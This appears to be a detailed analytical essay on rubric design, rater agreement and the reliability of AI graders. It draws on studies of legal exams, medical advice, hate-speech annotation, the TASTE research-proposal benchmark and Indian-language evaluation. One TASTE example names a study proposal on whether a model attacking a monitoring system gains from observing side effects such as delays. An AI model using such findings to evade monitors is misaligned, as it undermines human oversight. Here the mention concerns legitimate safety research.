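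### Rewriting "gives safe advice"

Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is fine for a sore knee. Two doctors might defensibly disagree on whether a particular answer "gives safe advice". A rubric could replace that question with four criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | 3 |
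| Tells the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking it | 3 |
| Names a sign of bleeding that needs urgent care, such as black stools | 2 |
| Does not recommend a similar painkiller, such as naproxen | 2 |

A grader can usually settle each criterion by reading the answer. If two graders give different totals, they can see which criterion caused the difference, and the developer can see which warning the model tends to leave out. Graders still need some judgment. If an answer mentions that "some people prefer naproxen", they have to decide whether that is a recommendation, but this is a much smaller question than whether the advice is safe.

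The rewriting also loses some of what a doctor would consider when judging an answer. A doctor might think this answer excellent: "Don't take it. Ring your pharmacist today and ask what is safe with warfarin." It earns only 5 of 10 points because it names neither the risk nor a warning sign. Another answer could meet all four criteria and then suggest skipping warfarin for a few days to make room for the ibuprofen. Stopping warfarin can lead to a blood clot, but the answer would earn full marks because the rubric's author didn't foresee that mistake.

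The points cause trouble too. An answer that recommends naproxen but meets the other three criteria still earns 8 out of 10. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, propose a measure of this weakness. If all the points are positive and criterion i is worth wᵢ of them, an answer that fails only that criterion keeps this share of the score:

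1 − wᵢ / Σwₖ

Here that is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The author could give the naproxen criterion more points, but the other criteria would then count for less. It may be better to make this criterion a condition for passing, so that an answer recommending naproxen fails whatever else it contains.

Nagl describes a Polish study in which an AI grader overlooked fundamental errors in three judgments that models had written for an exam to join the country's public-procurement appeals board. The examining committee had failed all three for these errors, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. The AI grader gave them 85 to 90, even though it had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. Nagl recommends defining such errors in advance, but nobody has tested whether this would have changed the AI grader's scores.

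### Prescribing one reading or inviting the raters' own

The warfarin rubric raises agreement partly because its author has already decided what safety means. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that anyone who collects labels should choose deliberately between descriptive and prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, raters apply their own views, and the labels work like a detailed opinion survey. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply the one view spelled out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it.

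To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table gives the agreement within each group, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Group | Question and guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
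| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | The prescriptive question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

In the control group, asking about criteria instead of feelings and adding a definition didn't raise agreement. These annotators also tended to disagree about the same posts as the descriptive group, which suggests they fell back on their own views. The high agreement in the prescriptive group must therefore have come mostly from the detailed guidelines.

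But the prescriptive group was answering a different question, whether a post meets a detailed set of criteria, which is close to a measurement question. Whether the post is hateful is still an interpretation question, and whoever wrote the guidelines has answered it for everyone. They had to decide, for example, how to treat a slur that the speaker quotes in order to condemn it. Röttger and colleagues point out that this can leave out minority beliefs if the people who hold them have no part in writing the rules.

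For example, the authorities could end the Thai bar examiners' dispute over the uncited section of the code by amending the grading regulation to cap the score when the citation is missing. Next year's examiners would probably agree with each other, but nobody would have shown that the lenient reading was mistaken.

Röttger and colleagues don't consider either prescriptive or descriptive labeling better in general. A social media company that has to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, and a researcher who wants to know what different groups find hateful needs descriptive ones. They criticize datasets whose creators never chose between the two, because those labels neither represent a range of opinion nor apply one standard consistently. The choice also determines whether to treat disagreement between raters as a reason to correct them and improve the guidelines, or as information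 to keep.

Guidelines can't remove judgment completely. Pairs of annotators in the prescriptive group still gave different labels about 6% of the time, and Röttger and colleagues expect every set of guidelines to have gaps that annotators must fill with their own views.

### Agreement on the wrong categories

A more serious objection is that raters can apply a rule consistently even when it measures the wrong thing. The UCLA study of television violence, for example, grouped *America's Funniest Home Videos* with *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A scheme could produce this result by counting falls and blows. Viewers also care whether anyone meant to cause harm, but that is harder to write into a rule.

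Kraus and Kroll conclude from the case that no set of guidelines can exhaustively define a subjective concept and still produce labels that match how people use it. They advise researchers to rely on concepts that most people understand but can't define precisely, and they compare these to US Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart's test for obscenity, "I know it when I see it". But raters who rely on intuition will disagree more. Kraus and Kroll still want clear instructions and practice rounds to reduce careless errors.

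AI graders can reach similarly empty agreement. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five AI graders score news summaries and identified the parts of the rubric that the graders disagreed on most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those parts to make them clearer, and agreement rose from 0.577 to about 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha. Rewriting the same number of other parts left agreement almost unchanged, so the method had found the wording that divided the graders.

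However, the clearer rubric did not bring the graders closer to human experts. Their rank correlation with the experts' scores changed by −0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, the rewriting did not clearly improve either kind of agreement.

This doesn't show that clarifying a rubric is useless. Claude never saw the human scores, and any examples it added were answers that all five AI graders had passed or all five had failed. So it could easily have made the AI graders' shared reading more explicit without bringing that reading closer to the experts'. Someone who knows why a criterion is in the rubric might do better, but would still need to check the result against people's judgments.

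### Standards that people can challenge

Defenders of explicit rubrics can reply that a written standard, even a bad one, gives people something to criticise. Röttger and colleagues make this argument for prescriptive guidelines, since people can read the belief in the guidelines and object to it. A critic of the warfarin rubric could point out that it has no criterion about stopping warfarin, and the developer could then add one and regrade the answers. If a panel had only voted that the answer was safe, the critic would have much less to criticise.

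According to Nagl, German examination law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade, though not to a justification of every point. If a candidate raises a substantiated objection, the original examiners must reconsider the grade themselves. Nagl argues that a rubric helps because others can separately check the standard, how the grader applied it, and the final decision. If an examiner finds a fault in the rubric during grading, Nagl wants a new version, with every script regraded on the changed criteria.

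Writing down a rubric's weights also lets others audit them. Aich and colleagues studied rubrics that experts had written for GDPval and for Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. This is a reason for human experts to review the weights, but it doesn't prove the weights are wrong, because an AI model playing five expert personas judged which criteria were essential.

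The reply shows persuasively that people can correct a bad rubric, but not that the rubric is right. People also have to be able to read a rubric to correct it. In 2021, the public learned of 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators because a whistleblower shared them. An appeal limited to whether the grader applied the rubric correctly would have upheld every label in the television study.

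### Do AI graders do better with separate criteria?

Even if a rubric describes the right standard, a developer has to decide how an AI grader should use it. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five methods:

- *Single rubric:* the grader reads the experts' own rubric and gives the whole answer one score.
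- *List of items:* the grader judges one required item at a time as present or absent, and the method adds up the points.
- *Criteria decomposition:* another model splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and an algorithm chooses their weights using answers that AI models wrote and scored.
- *Metaprompting:* a model rewrites the rubric with more detailed instructions.
- *DSPy:* software of that name adjusts the prompt to reduce errors on AI-written answers.

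Five models graded answers from four tests, and the researchers compared the models' scores with those of human experts. The table shows the models' average error, scaled so that results can be compared across tests.

| Test | What the human scores measured | Error with a single rubric | Error with separate criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE: 235 school essays | Overall quality | 0.129 | 0.156, machine-written criteria |
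| HarmBench: 596 replies to harmful requests | Whether the model complied, according to three people | 0.119 | 0.257, machine-written criteria |
| BioTAQ: 48 biology answers | Performance on a list of 1 to 22 criteria specific to the question | 0.168 | 0.146, list of items |
| TwistDNA: 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA | Success at the task, from 0 to 6 | 0.058 | 0.092, list of items |

Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. Their main finding, that it reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from a comparison with weaker grading models that used the same single rubrics. The reduction therefore mainly reflects the advantage of better models and is little evidence about how a single rubric compares with separate criteria.

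The direct comparison also favours the single rubric, except on BioTAQ, where the three smaller models did better grading one item at a time. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly worse, though within the margin of error. Smaller models may be worse at applying a long list of requirements all at once. All five models are old, so current graders might need item-by-item grading even less.

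Metaprompting and DSPy were less reliable. On HarmBench, metaprompting more than tripled the error of four of the five models and nearly tripled the fifth's. Evidently, a more elaborate rubric can move a grader further from the experts' standard.

### The case for detailed rubrics in law

Nagl's October 2026 review of legal grading seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Nagl finds that a task-specific analytic rubric increases agreement between AI and human graders more than anything else. In one study of German exams, GPT-5's weighted kappa with human graders rose from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law when it had a sample solution and a grading scheme. In another study, of 205 scripts from US law-school finals, its grades correlated with the professors' at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric and at 0.66 to 0.80 without it.

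Rubrics also help human graders agree. When graders of a German mock exam had a grading scheme, the spread of their grades fell from 5.25 points to 2.94. Rubrics that list only general qualities have worked much less well. When an AI grader judged legal answers for "correctness" without guidance on the task, its scores had a correlation of only 0.02 to 0.08 with legal experts' judgments.

Rubrics don't always help, however. The sample solution and grading scheme that helped GPT-5 on the German exams lowered GPT-5.1's agreement. Nagl also reports a study in which lawyers did much better without a rubric, when they chose the better of two answers.

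In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. They set the levels with instructions about six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. Each of 51 lawyers then did one of two things on each task they graded: score three answers with an expert-written rubric, or compare such answers in pairs.

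| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Comparisons won by the answer of the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time for one evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlations make the difference look larger than it was for an individual lawyer. The researchers calculated them after pooling about 17 lawyers' judgments for each task and method, and pooling magnifies a moderate advantage. If 17 people each independently have a 66.9% chance of choosing the better answer, their majority will be right about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if each has a 54.2% chance.

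Length explains part of the lawyers' success. Excellent answers were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer in 300 pairs and had lawyers judge them. They estimate that about 66% of the pairwise method's advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that part, the higher-level answer would win about 56% of comparisons, hardly more than with the rubric. This comparison isn't quite fair, because length may have helped the rubric scores too. A preference for longer answers also isn't necessarily a bias, since a legal answer that covers more exceptions will usually be both longer and better.

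### What could reconcile these findings

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when you separate how detailed a rubric is from how the grader uses it. The "single rubric" that did well on BioTAQ was detailed, and biologists had written it specifically for each question. On the US law exams, GPT-5 agreed best with the professors when it had the most detailed rubric, but asking it to score each element separately did not improve agreement. That finding comes from only four exams, but it fits RAND's results. A capable grader seems to benefit from a detailed standard for the task but to need little help breaking the task into parts.

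Who writes the criteria also matters. The RAND researchers had a model write the separate criteria for PERSUADE and HarmBench, the tests on which decomposition did worse than the single rubric. A person reviewed those criteria but changed nothing. Nagl cites several studies in which machine-written rubrics were worse than experts' rubrics. RAND's results are therefore weak evidence against criteria an expert has written carefully.

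The kind of question could explain the rest. For HarmBench, people judged whether a model complied with a harmful request. The decomposition replaced this fairly clear question with nine subcriteria, so it isn't surprising that their weighted sum matched people's verdicts less well. In *JudgmentBench*, the levels differed in qualities such as depth and nuance. About three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, probably because an intermediate answer often contained the same required points as an excellent one. The rubrics may have measured those points well and still missed most of what distinguished the levels.

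The studies also used different standards of success. The US law study used the professors' own grades, which a professor's rubric should help a model reproduce. Yang and colleagues tested whether lawyers could recover an order that came from neither method, so their rubrics had no such advantage. The pairwise method can show only which of two answers is better, not whether either is good enough to pass. A bare preference also doesn't tell whoever wrote the losing answer why it lost.

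In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, a study of essays and instruction-following, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found that simpler, separate criteria did not reliably bring AI graders' scores closer to people's. Examples and added context tended to improve agreement, while more complex rubrics tended to reduce it. On one essay question, these additions raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores for word choice from 0.452 to 0.554 but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.547 to 0.507, so a developer should test examples with the model that will do the grading.

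### What to write for each kind of question

For a measurement question, a rubric should contain the accepted answer, its source, and the tolerance. If the criterion is the notice period in the bakery's contract, the rubric could accept "60 days" and "sixty days" but reject "two months", which can be 59 or 62 days. Once the rubric includes the answer and tolerance, more description probably adds little, since Lin found that the official answer provides most of the benefit. A program should add up the points, because models make arithmetic mistakes.

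Some criteria also depend on others, and the rubric needs a rule for them. In Nagl's example, legal question A, worth 4 points, determines whether question B, worth 6, arises. Suppose a candidate gives a defensible answer to A that makes B irrelevant. Marking the script out of 10 penalises a legitimate solution, but marking it out of 4 gives full marks for less work. Only the examiner can decide what a comparable performance would be. If the candidate gets A wrong, the grader should judge B by what follows from the candidate's own answer, to avoid punishing one mistake twice.

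For an interpretation question, the rubric should explain the purpose of the criterion, give examples of graded answers, and state the range of grades that a careful rater may give. For the warfarin answer, these could look as follows:

| Part of the rubric | "The warning is proportionate" |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The user should understand that ibuprofen needs a professional's approval, without becoming afraid of taking warfarin |
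| Anchor examples | One answer that earns 4 points, one that earns 2 and one that earns 0, each with the reason |
| Permitted range | A blunt warning and a gentle one may both earn 3 or 4; a warning that the user could take as optional may earn at most 1 |

A rubric's stated purpose helps a rater judge an answer that the rubric's author didn't foresee, and the examples show what the points mean without an exhaustive definition. People should choose and grade these examples, because examples on which AI graders already agree may only reinforce the graders' own reading, as may have happened in Han and Kim's experiment. The acceptable range rules out clear mistakes but leaves room for defensible differences, and a developer can narrow it if an application needs one consistent policy.

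A rubric can also reserve a small part of the score for qualities that its criteria miss. Nagl suggests up to a tenth of the points, which a grader may award only with a written reason. A sound solution that nobody expected could earn them, for instance. On the warfarin question, this would give the two-sentence answer about ringing the pharmacist one more point, for a total of 6 out of 10. If the developer thinks that is still too low, the four criteria need to change.

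## When does agreement among several raters make a grade better?

Even a good rubric leaves some criteria to a rater's judgment, and people have to create and correct an answer key. A developer could ask several raters instead of one to do either job. Whether this improves the grade depends mostly on whether the raters tend to make the same mistakes and whether the question has a right grade.

### What a majority vote adds

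Suppose three raters each answer a pass-or-fail measurement question correctly with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which has the probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Majority voting makes grades more accurate only if the raters are usually right. If three raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time (a 34.3% chance that all three are right plus a 44.1% chance that exactly two are). With nine such raters, the majority is right 90.1% of the time. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35.2% with three raters and 26.7% with nine.

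The raters' average accuracy isn't enough to predict which will happen. Suppose 40% of the contracts in a set have an amendment on the last page that changes the notice period, and most raters overlook it. They get 90% of the plain contracts right but only 40% of the amended ones, so their average accuracy is 70%.

| Raters voting | Plain contracts | Amended contracts | All contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
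| 1 | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 72.4% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 26.7% | 70.6% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 60% |

Three raters do slightly better than one, nine do slightly worse than three, and a huge panel does much worse than a single rater. Before relying on a vote, a developer should therefore check some items against a reliable source and look for the kinds that most raters get wrong.

### Averages and shared errors

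For scores on a scale, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average. If R is the reliability of one rater's scores, the average of k raters has the reliability:

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

For the law professors in the 1968 study, R was 0.58, so the average of three of them would have had a reliability of 0.81. The physicians in HealthBench had a kappa of about 0.36. If we treat that as the reliability of one physician, the formula gives a combined reliability of 0.53 for two physicians, and it takes eight to exceed 0.8.

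Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* explains that adding test questions doesn't help if the problem is disagreement among raters. If the same raters grade every model, a rater's general strictness does little harm to the comparison, but a rater's particular reaction to one model's work can change the ranking. Averaging over more raters reduces both effects, as long as the raters' errors are independent.

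They often aren't. If each rater's error has the variance σ² and any two raters' errors correlate at r, the error of the average has the variance:

σ²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

A panel of n independent raters would have an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective size of the panel:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With a correlation of r = 0.5 between raters, nine raters count as 9/5 = 1.8 independent ones. Three raters already count as 1.5, so tripling the panel adds only 0.3, and no panel with this correlation can count as more than two. Panels of AI graders are especially prone to correlated grades because different models often share preferences.

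Shared errors also make the Spearman-Brown result look better than it should. Suppose half the variance in each rater's scores reflects the quality of the answers, a quarter comes from a shared preference for long answers, and a quarter is each rater's own error. Any two raters' scores then correlate at 0.75, and the formula gives nine raters a reliability of 0.96. But only 64% of the variance in their average reflects quality. Most of the rest comes from the shared preference for length, which no statistic based on the raters' agreement can detect.

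### When there is no right grade to vote for

These calculations assume that raters can be right or wrong. They support using a panel for measurement questions that have no answer key, such as whether a photographed retina is diseased, but not for deciding whether the advice to the bakery owner is proportionate, because "right 70% of the time" has no meaning there.

On an interpretation question, a panel can still estimate how many people in some population would accept a grade. Suppose 60% of commercial lawyers would call a piece of legal advice proportionate. The majority of a random panel of three would agree with them 64.8% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 25 would do so 84.6% of the time. The larger panel is more likely to match what most lawyers think, but its vote doesn't show that the other 40% are mistaken. Reporting only the majority vote also leaves out the most informative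 result, which is the share of lawyers who accept the grade.

Requiring unanimity doesn't ensure that a grade reflects the majority view. Three lawyers chosen at random would all agree only 28% of the time, and in nearly a quarter of those cases they would agree on the minority view. A developer couldn't tell from three matching grades which view they reflected.

The grade also depends on which population the panel represents. If most lawyers would accept a piece of advice but only 30% of small-business owners would, a panel of nine lawyers would probably pass it and a panel of nine owners would probably fail it, without either panel making a mistake.

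*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) proposes making this choice explicit. Its system learns from many people's labels of online comments and predicts how each of those people would label a new one. A developer specifies which groups should sit on the jury and in what proportions. For a toxicity filter, the developer might give more seats to women and Black people, who are common targets of online harassment. The system then selects suitable jurors and combines their predicted labels into a verdict. The developer can also see which jurors would dissent. When practitioners chose their own juries, their choices changed 14% of the classifications.

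Stating the jury's composition is a good way to deal with hidden choices, because anyone can read it and object. But somebody still has to decide who should be on the jury, and the method doesn't include a way to do that. The votes are also predictions, which are likely to be less accurate for people who labelled few comments.

### Voting or discussion

Raters who vote can't tell each other what they noticed. In the example of the amended contracts, each rater has a 40% chance of finding the amendment, so there is a 78.4% chance that at least one of three finds it. If that rater could tell the others to turn to the last page, the panel would be right 78.4% of the time, compared with 35.2% when it votes.

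A real discussion won't always go so well, because a confident rater who is wrong can persuade the others too. Grades given after a discussion are also no longer independent, and independence is what makes a second opinion valuable. So it makes sense to have raters record their own grades before the discussion, and to keep those grades.

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2018) compared voting with adjudication in *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and doctors grade its severity from photographs. Retinal specialists settled their disagreements by discussion, and their consensus served as the reference. A majority vote of ophthalmologists caught 83.8% of the cases that the specialists had graded as moderate or worse.

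The two methods produced different grades for 193 photographs. The most common cause, in 36% of these, was that the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 20% involved artifacts in the image. A microaneurysm is easy to overlook, so two ophthalmologists can miss the same one and outvote a third who saw it.

The result favours adjudication for measurement questions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of discussion, because the specialists who discussed the photographs also had more training in retinal disease than the ophthalmologists who voted. The specialists' consensus was also the reference, so any mistakes in it went uncounted.

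### Discussion among safety researchers

Discussion may work differently on questions that depend more on judgment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested discussion on the question of which of two AI safety research proposals is better. They wanted to test whether models could make such choices, and had no outcomes to check the answers against.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts about problems in the field. One proposal was to measure whether a model attacking a monitoring system does better if it can observe side effects such as delays. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience graded the proposals, with four researchers grading each prompt's proposals. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence for each prompt as weak, medium or strong.

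The four researchers first worked alone, with 90 minutes for every five prompts. They then split into two pairs, and each pair spent an hour discussing its disagreements on those prompts. Afterwards each researcher revised their own scores, without having to reach a consensus.

To test whether this helped, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. This is a much better check than comparing discussion partners, who could agree just because one gave in to the other.

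| Researcher's confidence | Agreement with the other pair before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Guessing would produce about 50% agreement. The main result is that agreement rose from 53% for all preferences before discussion to 68% for strongly confident preferences after it. When the researchers kept every preference, agreement fell to 49% after discussion. Without discussion, agreement among strongly confident preferences was only 59%.

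Baig and colleagues also averaged the scores that discussion partners had given before they talked. This produced 57% agreement, so they concluded that the discussion had added information that the separate scores didn't contain. It is unsurprising that averaging didn't help, because agreement of 53% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1 between two researchers' scores. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of two such scores has a reliability below 0.2.

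The evidence for discussion is weaker than the percentages suggest, however. The 68% comes from about 60 comparisons, the 59% from 70, and the 57% from 44. Differences of 9 or 11 points between samples this small could easily arise by chance. The comparisons also overlap, since the same researchers and proposals appear in many of them.

### Why the researchers disagreed

The recorded discussions are at least as informative as the scores. Anthropic's Fable 5 model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

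| Main cause | Share | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% | Running the experiment |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Nothing in the proposal |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Rereading it |
| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% | Finding the earlier work |
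| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer proposal |
| Uncertainty about how far the proposal answered the prompt | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| Other | 19% | – |

The last column is an interpretation added to the study's categories. On this reading, only the 21% about how to weigh different qualities clearly falls under interpretation questions. Misreadings and ignorance of earlier work account for 26%, and discussion can often correct these immediately.

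The largest category, measurement questions that can't be answered yet, is less obvious. Two researchers may both have good reasons for disagreeing about whether a technique will generalise, but an experiment could show that one of them was wrong. Until there is a result, agreement among researchers serves as a substitute.

In one discussion, a researcher preferred a simple proposal because it was a sensible first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and cited research that made another proposal more promising. After they exchanged reasons, she gave the two proposals equal scores but still ranked her choice first, and her partner's ranking didn't change either. Forcing them to agree would have hidden a difference that both had explained.

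### From 68% to 77%

To build the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. Adding pairs from different prompts gave them many more comparisons. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. Before this limit, one proposal had appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. The final test has 92 pairs, and they estimate that other experts agree with its labels 77% of the time.

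Often no single researcher in another discussion pair had scored both proposals, so in those cases Baig and colleagues drew one researcher's score for each proposal and compared the two. They found 83% agreement on the 50 pairs that allowed a more usual comparison. The estimate also depends somewhat on which pairs the cap removed, and it ranged from 70% to 82% when part of that choice was random.

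Four people graded every proposal, but the label for each pair is one researcher's preference. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another supplied 27, so the test mostly reflects two people's preferences. A majority of the other researchers agreed with the label on 63 pairs and disagreed with it on 16. On the remaining 13, they were evenly split or expressed no clear preference. If the two-track rule required majority support for the label, it would remove nearly a third of the pairs.

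### How models scored

Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, matching 60% of the labels. Kimi K3 matched 59%, Claude Opus 5 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, and the lowest model 41%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at low effort.

Some of the gap came from a difference in standards. Under the rubric, graders were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but the models often did. When the prompts were visible, Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on pairs from different prompts and only 31% on the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. Hiding the prompts raised five models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points.

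The comparison with people also favours the people. The researchers had discussed the proposals before giving the scores behind the 77%, while each model worked alone. Before discussion, and with no selection of pairs, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A fairer conclusion is that the models did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals, on pairs that one of those researchers had found clear.

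Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. They also caution that 92 pairs are too few to conclude much about which models are better.

### What clear cases leave out

Baig and colleagues had a good reason to look for pairs that people agree on. If experts split evenly on a pair, a test that accepts only one preference rewards a model for guessing whose preference the developer happened to record. Removing such pairs also removes some misreadings and careless scores.

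After discussion, the researchers made about 540 comparisons between proposals for the same prompt, but only 19 passed the filters for confidence and score gap. A mentor choosing between two strong proposals would rarely see a difference as clear as in those 19. A model could therefore do well on the test and still be no help with close decisions, which are the ones where people most want a second opinion.

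The filters may also favour familiar ideas. Researchers can score a well-established type of project quickly and confidently, while an unusual proposal may excite only one of them and leave most unsure. Nobody has checked whether this happened in TASTE. A developer could find out by comparing the novelty of the kept and discarded pairs.

The 77% therefore measures expert agreement on selected pairs rather than how well experts judge research proposals. Publishing the number of discarded pairs and the reasons for discarding them next to any such figure would be useful. A developer could also keep the full spread of grades for the contested pairs, which requires scoring models differently.

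### Does a track record give the right answer?

Another way to avoid relying on a panel is to compare its judgments with later outcomes. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) did this for management research in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. They took 120 recently published articles, split equally among journals in four tiers of prestige, and turned each into a short pitch containing only the research question and its theoretical framing. Raters had to name the journal's tier from the pitch.

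The raters included 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who each judged eight pitches. Individually they named the correct tier 36.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the 89 pitches where it wasn't tied, or 37 of all 120 pitches. With 89 pitches, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the improvement over individual editors is uncertain.

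A much larger panel of doctoral and postdoctoral researchers did no better than the editors. Each pitch had about 21 ratings from this junior panel and about three from editors, and the junior panel's majority was right on 40.8% of the 103 untied pitches. If raters share misconceptions about what top journals publish, adding more raters can't help much.

The editors' agreement on the exact tier was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.047, but Krippendorff's alpha with partial credit for nearby tiers was 0.307. Gong and colleagues conclude that the editors had a rough shared sense of which pitches were better but put the boundaries between tiers in different places. Asking them to compare two pitches might therefore have worked better than asking for a tier. Editors who felt sure were no more likely to be right, which is a reason for caution about filtering by confidence, a method TASTE relies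 on.

A small model did much better than the editors after training on the publication records of 4,479 other pitches. It named the correct tier 59.2% of the time, while 11 leading models without this training averaged 31.1%. These records evidently contain a pattern that a model can learn but the editors couldn't reproduce from the pitches.

That pattern isn't necessarily quality. Which tier of journal published an article is a measurement question that can be answered from the publication record. Whether the idea deserved attention is an interpretation question, and the record shows only how one journal's reviewers and editors answered it. They had also read the methods and results, which the panel never saw. An editor could correctly judge an idea ordinary even if excellent data got the article into a top journal.

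Gong and colleagues accept that publication tier is a proxy for quality, but argue that a field's publication record can be more consistent than any single reviewer because it combines thousands of noisy decisions over many years. The same argument supports averaging a panel's grades, and in both cases it is weaker when errors are shared. They acknowledge, for instance, that a model trained on the record may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant schools of thought. The pitches also came only from published articles, so the test can't show whether anyone would recognise a good idea that every journal had rejected.

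Citations have similar problems. *TastyBench* (2025) measures research taste by whether a model can predict how quickly papers gather citations, but says this may be a flawed proxy. Gong and colleagues object that citations also depend on a journal's prestige and the author's connections. The number of citations is a fact, but researchers decide whom to cite partly by judgment and habit.

Experimental results come closer to an independent check. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Sherburn measured how much computing a model's experiments needed to match the best human expert's score on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

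In Sherburn's test, the task scores showed how well the experiments had worked, so no panel had to agree that they were tasteful. But Sherburn chose the problems in advance, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can recognise a problem worth solving. Similarly, carrying out the proposals in TASTE could settle many disagreements about whether a technique would generalise, but two researchers could accept all the results and still disagree about whether an important project with a small chance of success was better than a modest one likely to work.

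## How accurate are AI graders on each kind of question?

The best test of whether AI graders do better on measurement questions would have the same graders and the same people score the same answers on both kinds of question. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* comes closest to this. It covers 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages to questions about health, finance and everyday life.

Three people and five AI graders, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1, scored each answer on three rubrics: task quality, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (made-up content). The researchers class task quality as objective, because graders can verify whether an answer meets the task's requirements, and the other two as subjective. The table shows the average correlation between two graders' scores.

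| | Task quality | Linguistic acceptability | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.474 | 0.357 | 0.364 |
| Two AI graders | 0.530 | 0.356 | 0.349 |
| An AI grader and a person | 0.418 | 0.207 | 0.239 |
| AI–person correlation as a share of person–person | 88% | 58% | 66% |

On the two subjective rubrics, the AI graders agreed with one another about as much as people did, but much less with people.

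### Measuring agreement as an angle

The researchers also express agreement as an angle. Imagine a grader's scores as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each answer, after subtracting the grader's average score. If two graders see the same differences between answers, their arrows point the same way and the angle is 0°. If their scores are unrelated, the angle is 90°. With r for the correlation, the angle is:

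θ = arccos |r|

For a single rubric, the angle therefore contains the same information as the size of the correlation. A fair comparison measures the AI graders against one person rather than the average of several, because the average contains less noise and is easier to match. On task quality, the AI graders' correlation is 0.418 with one person and 0.519 with the average of all three people. The second figure is higher than the 0.474 between two people, but only because the average is an easier target.

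The researchers set aside one person at a time and compared that person and each AI grader with the average of the other two people. On task quality, the person was 56.4° from that average and the AI graders had a mean of 60.7°, a gap of 4.3°. The gap was 11.0° for linguistic acceptability and 9.3° for hallucinations. The best AI grader did slightly better than the person on task quality, but none did on the other two rubrics.

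### Why more AI graders don't close the gap

The average of just two AI graders matched the other human graders on task quality better than the held-out human grader did. On the subjective rubrics, even the average of all five AI graders matched them less well than the held-out human did.

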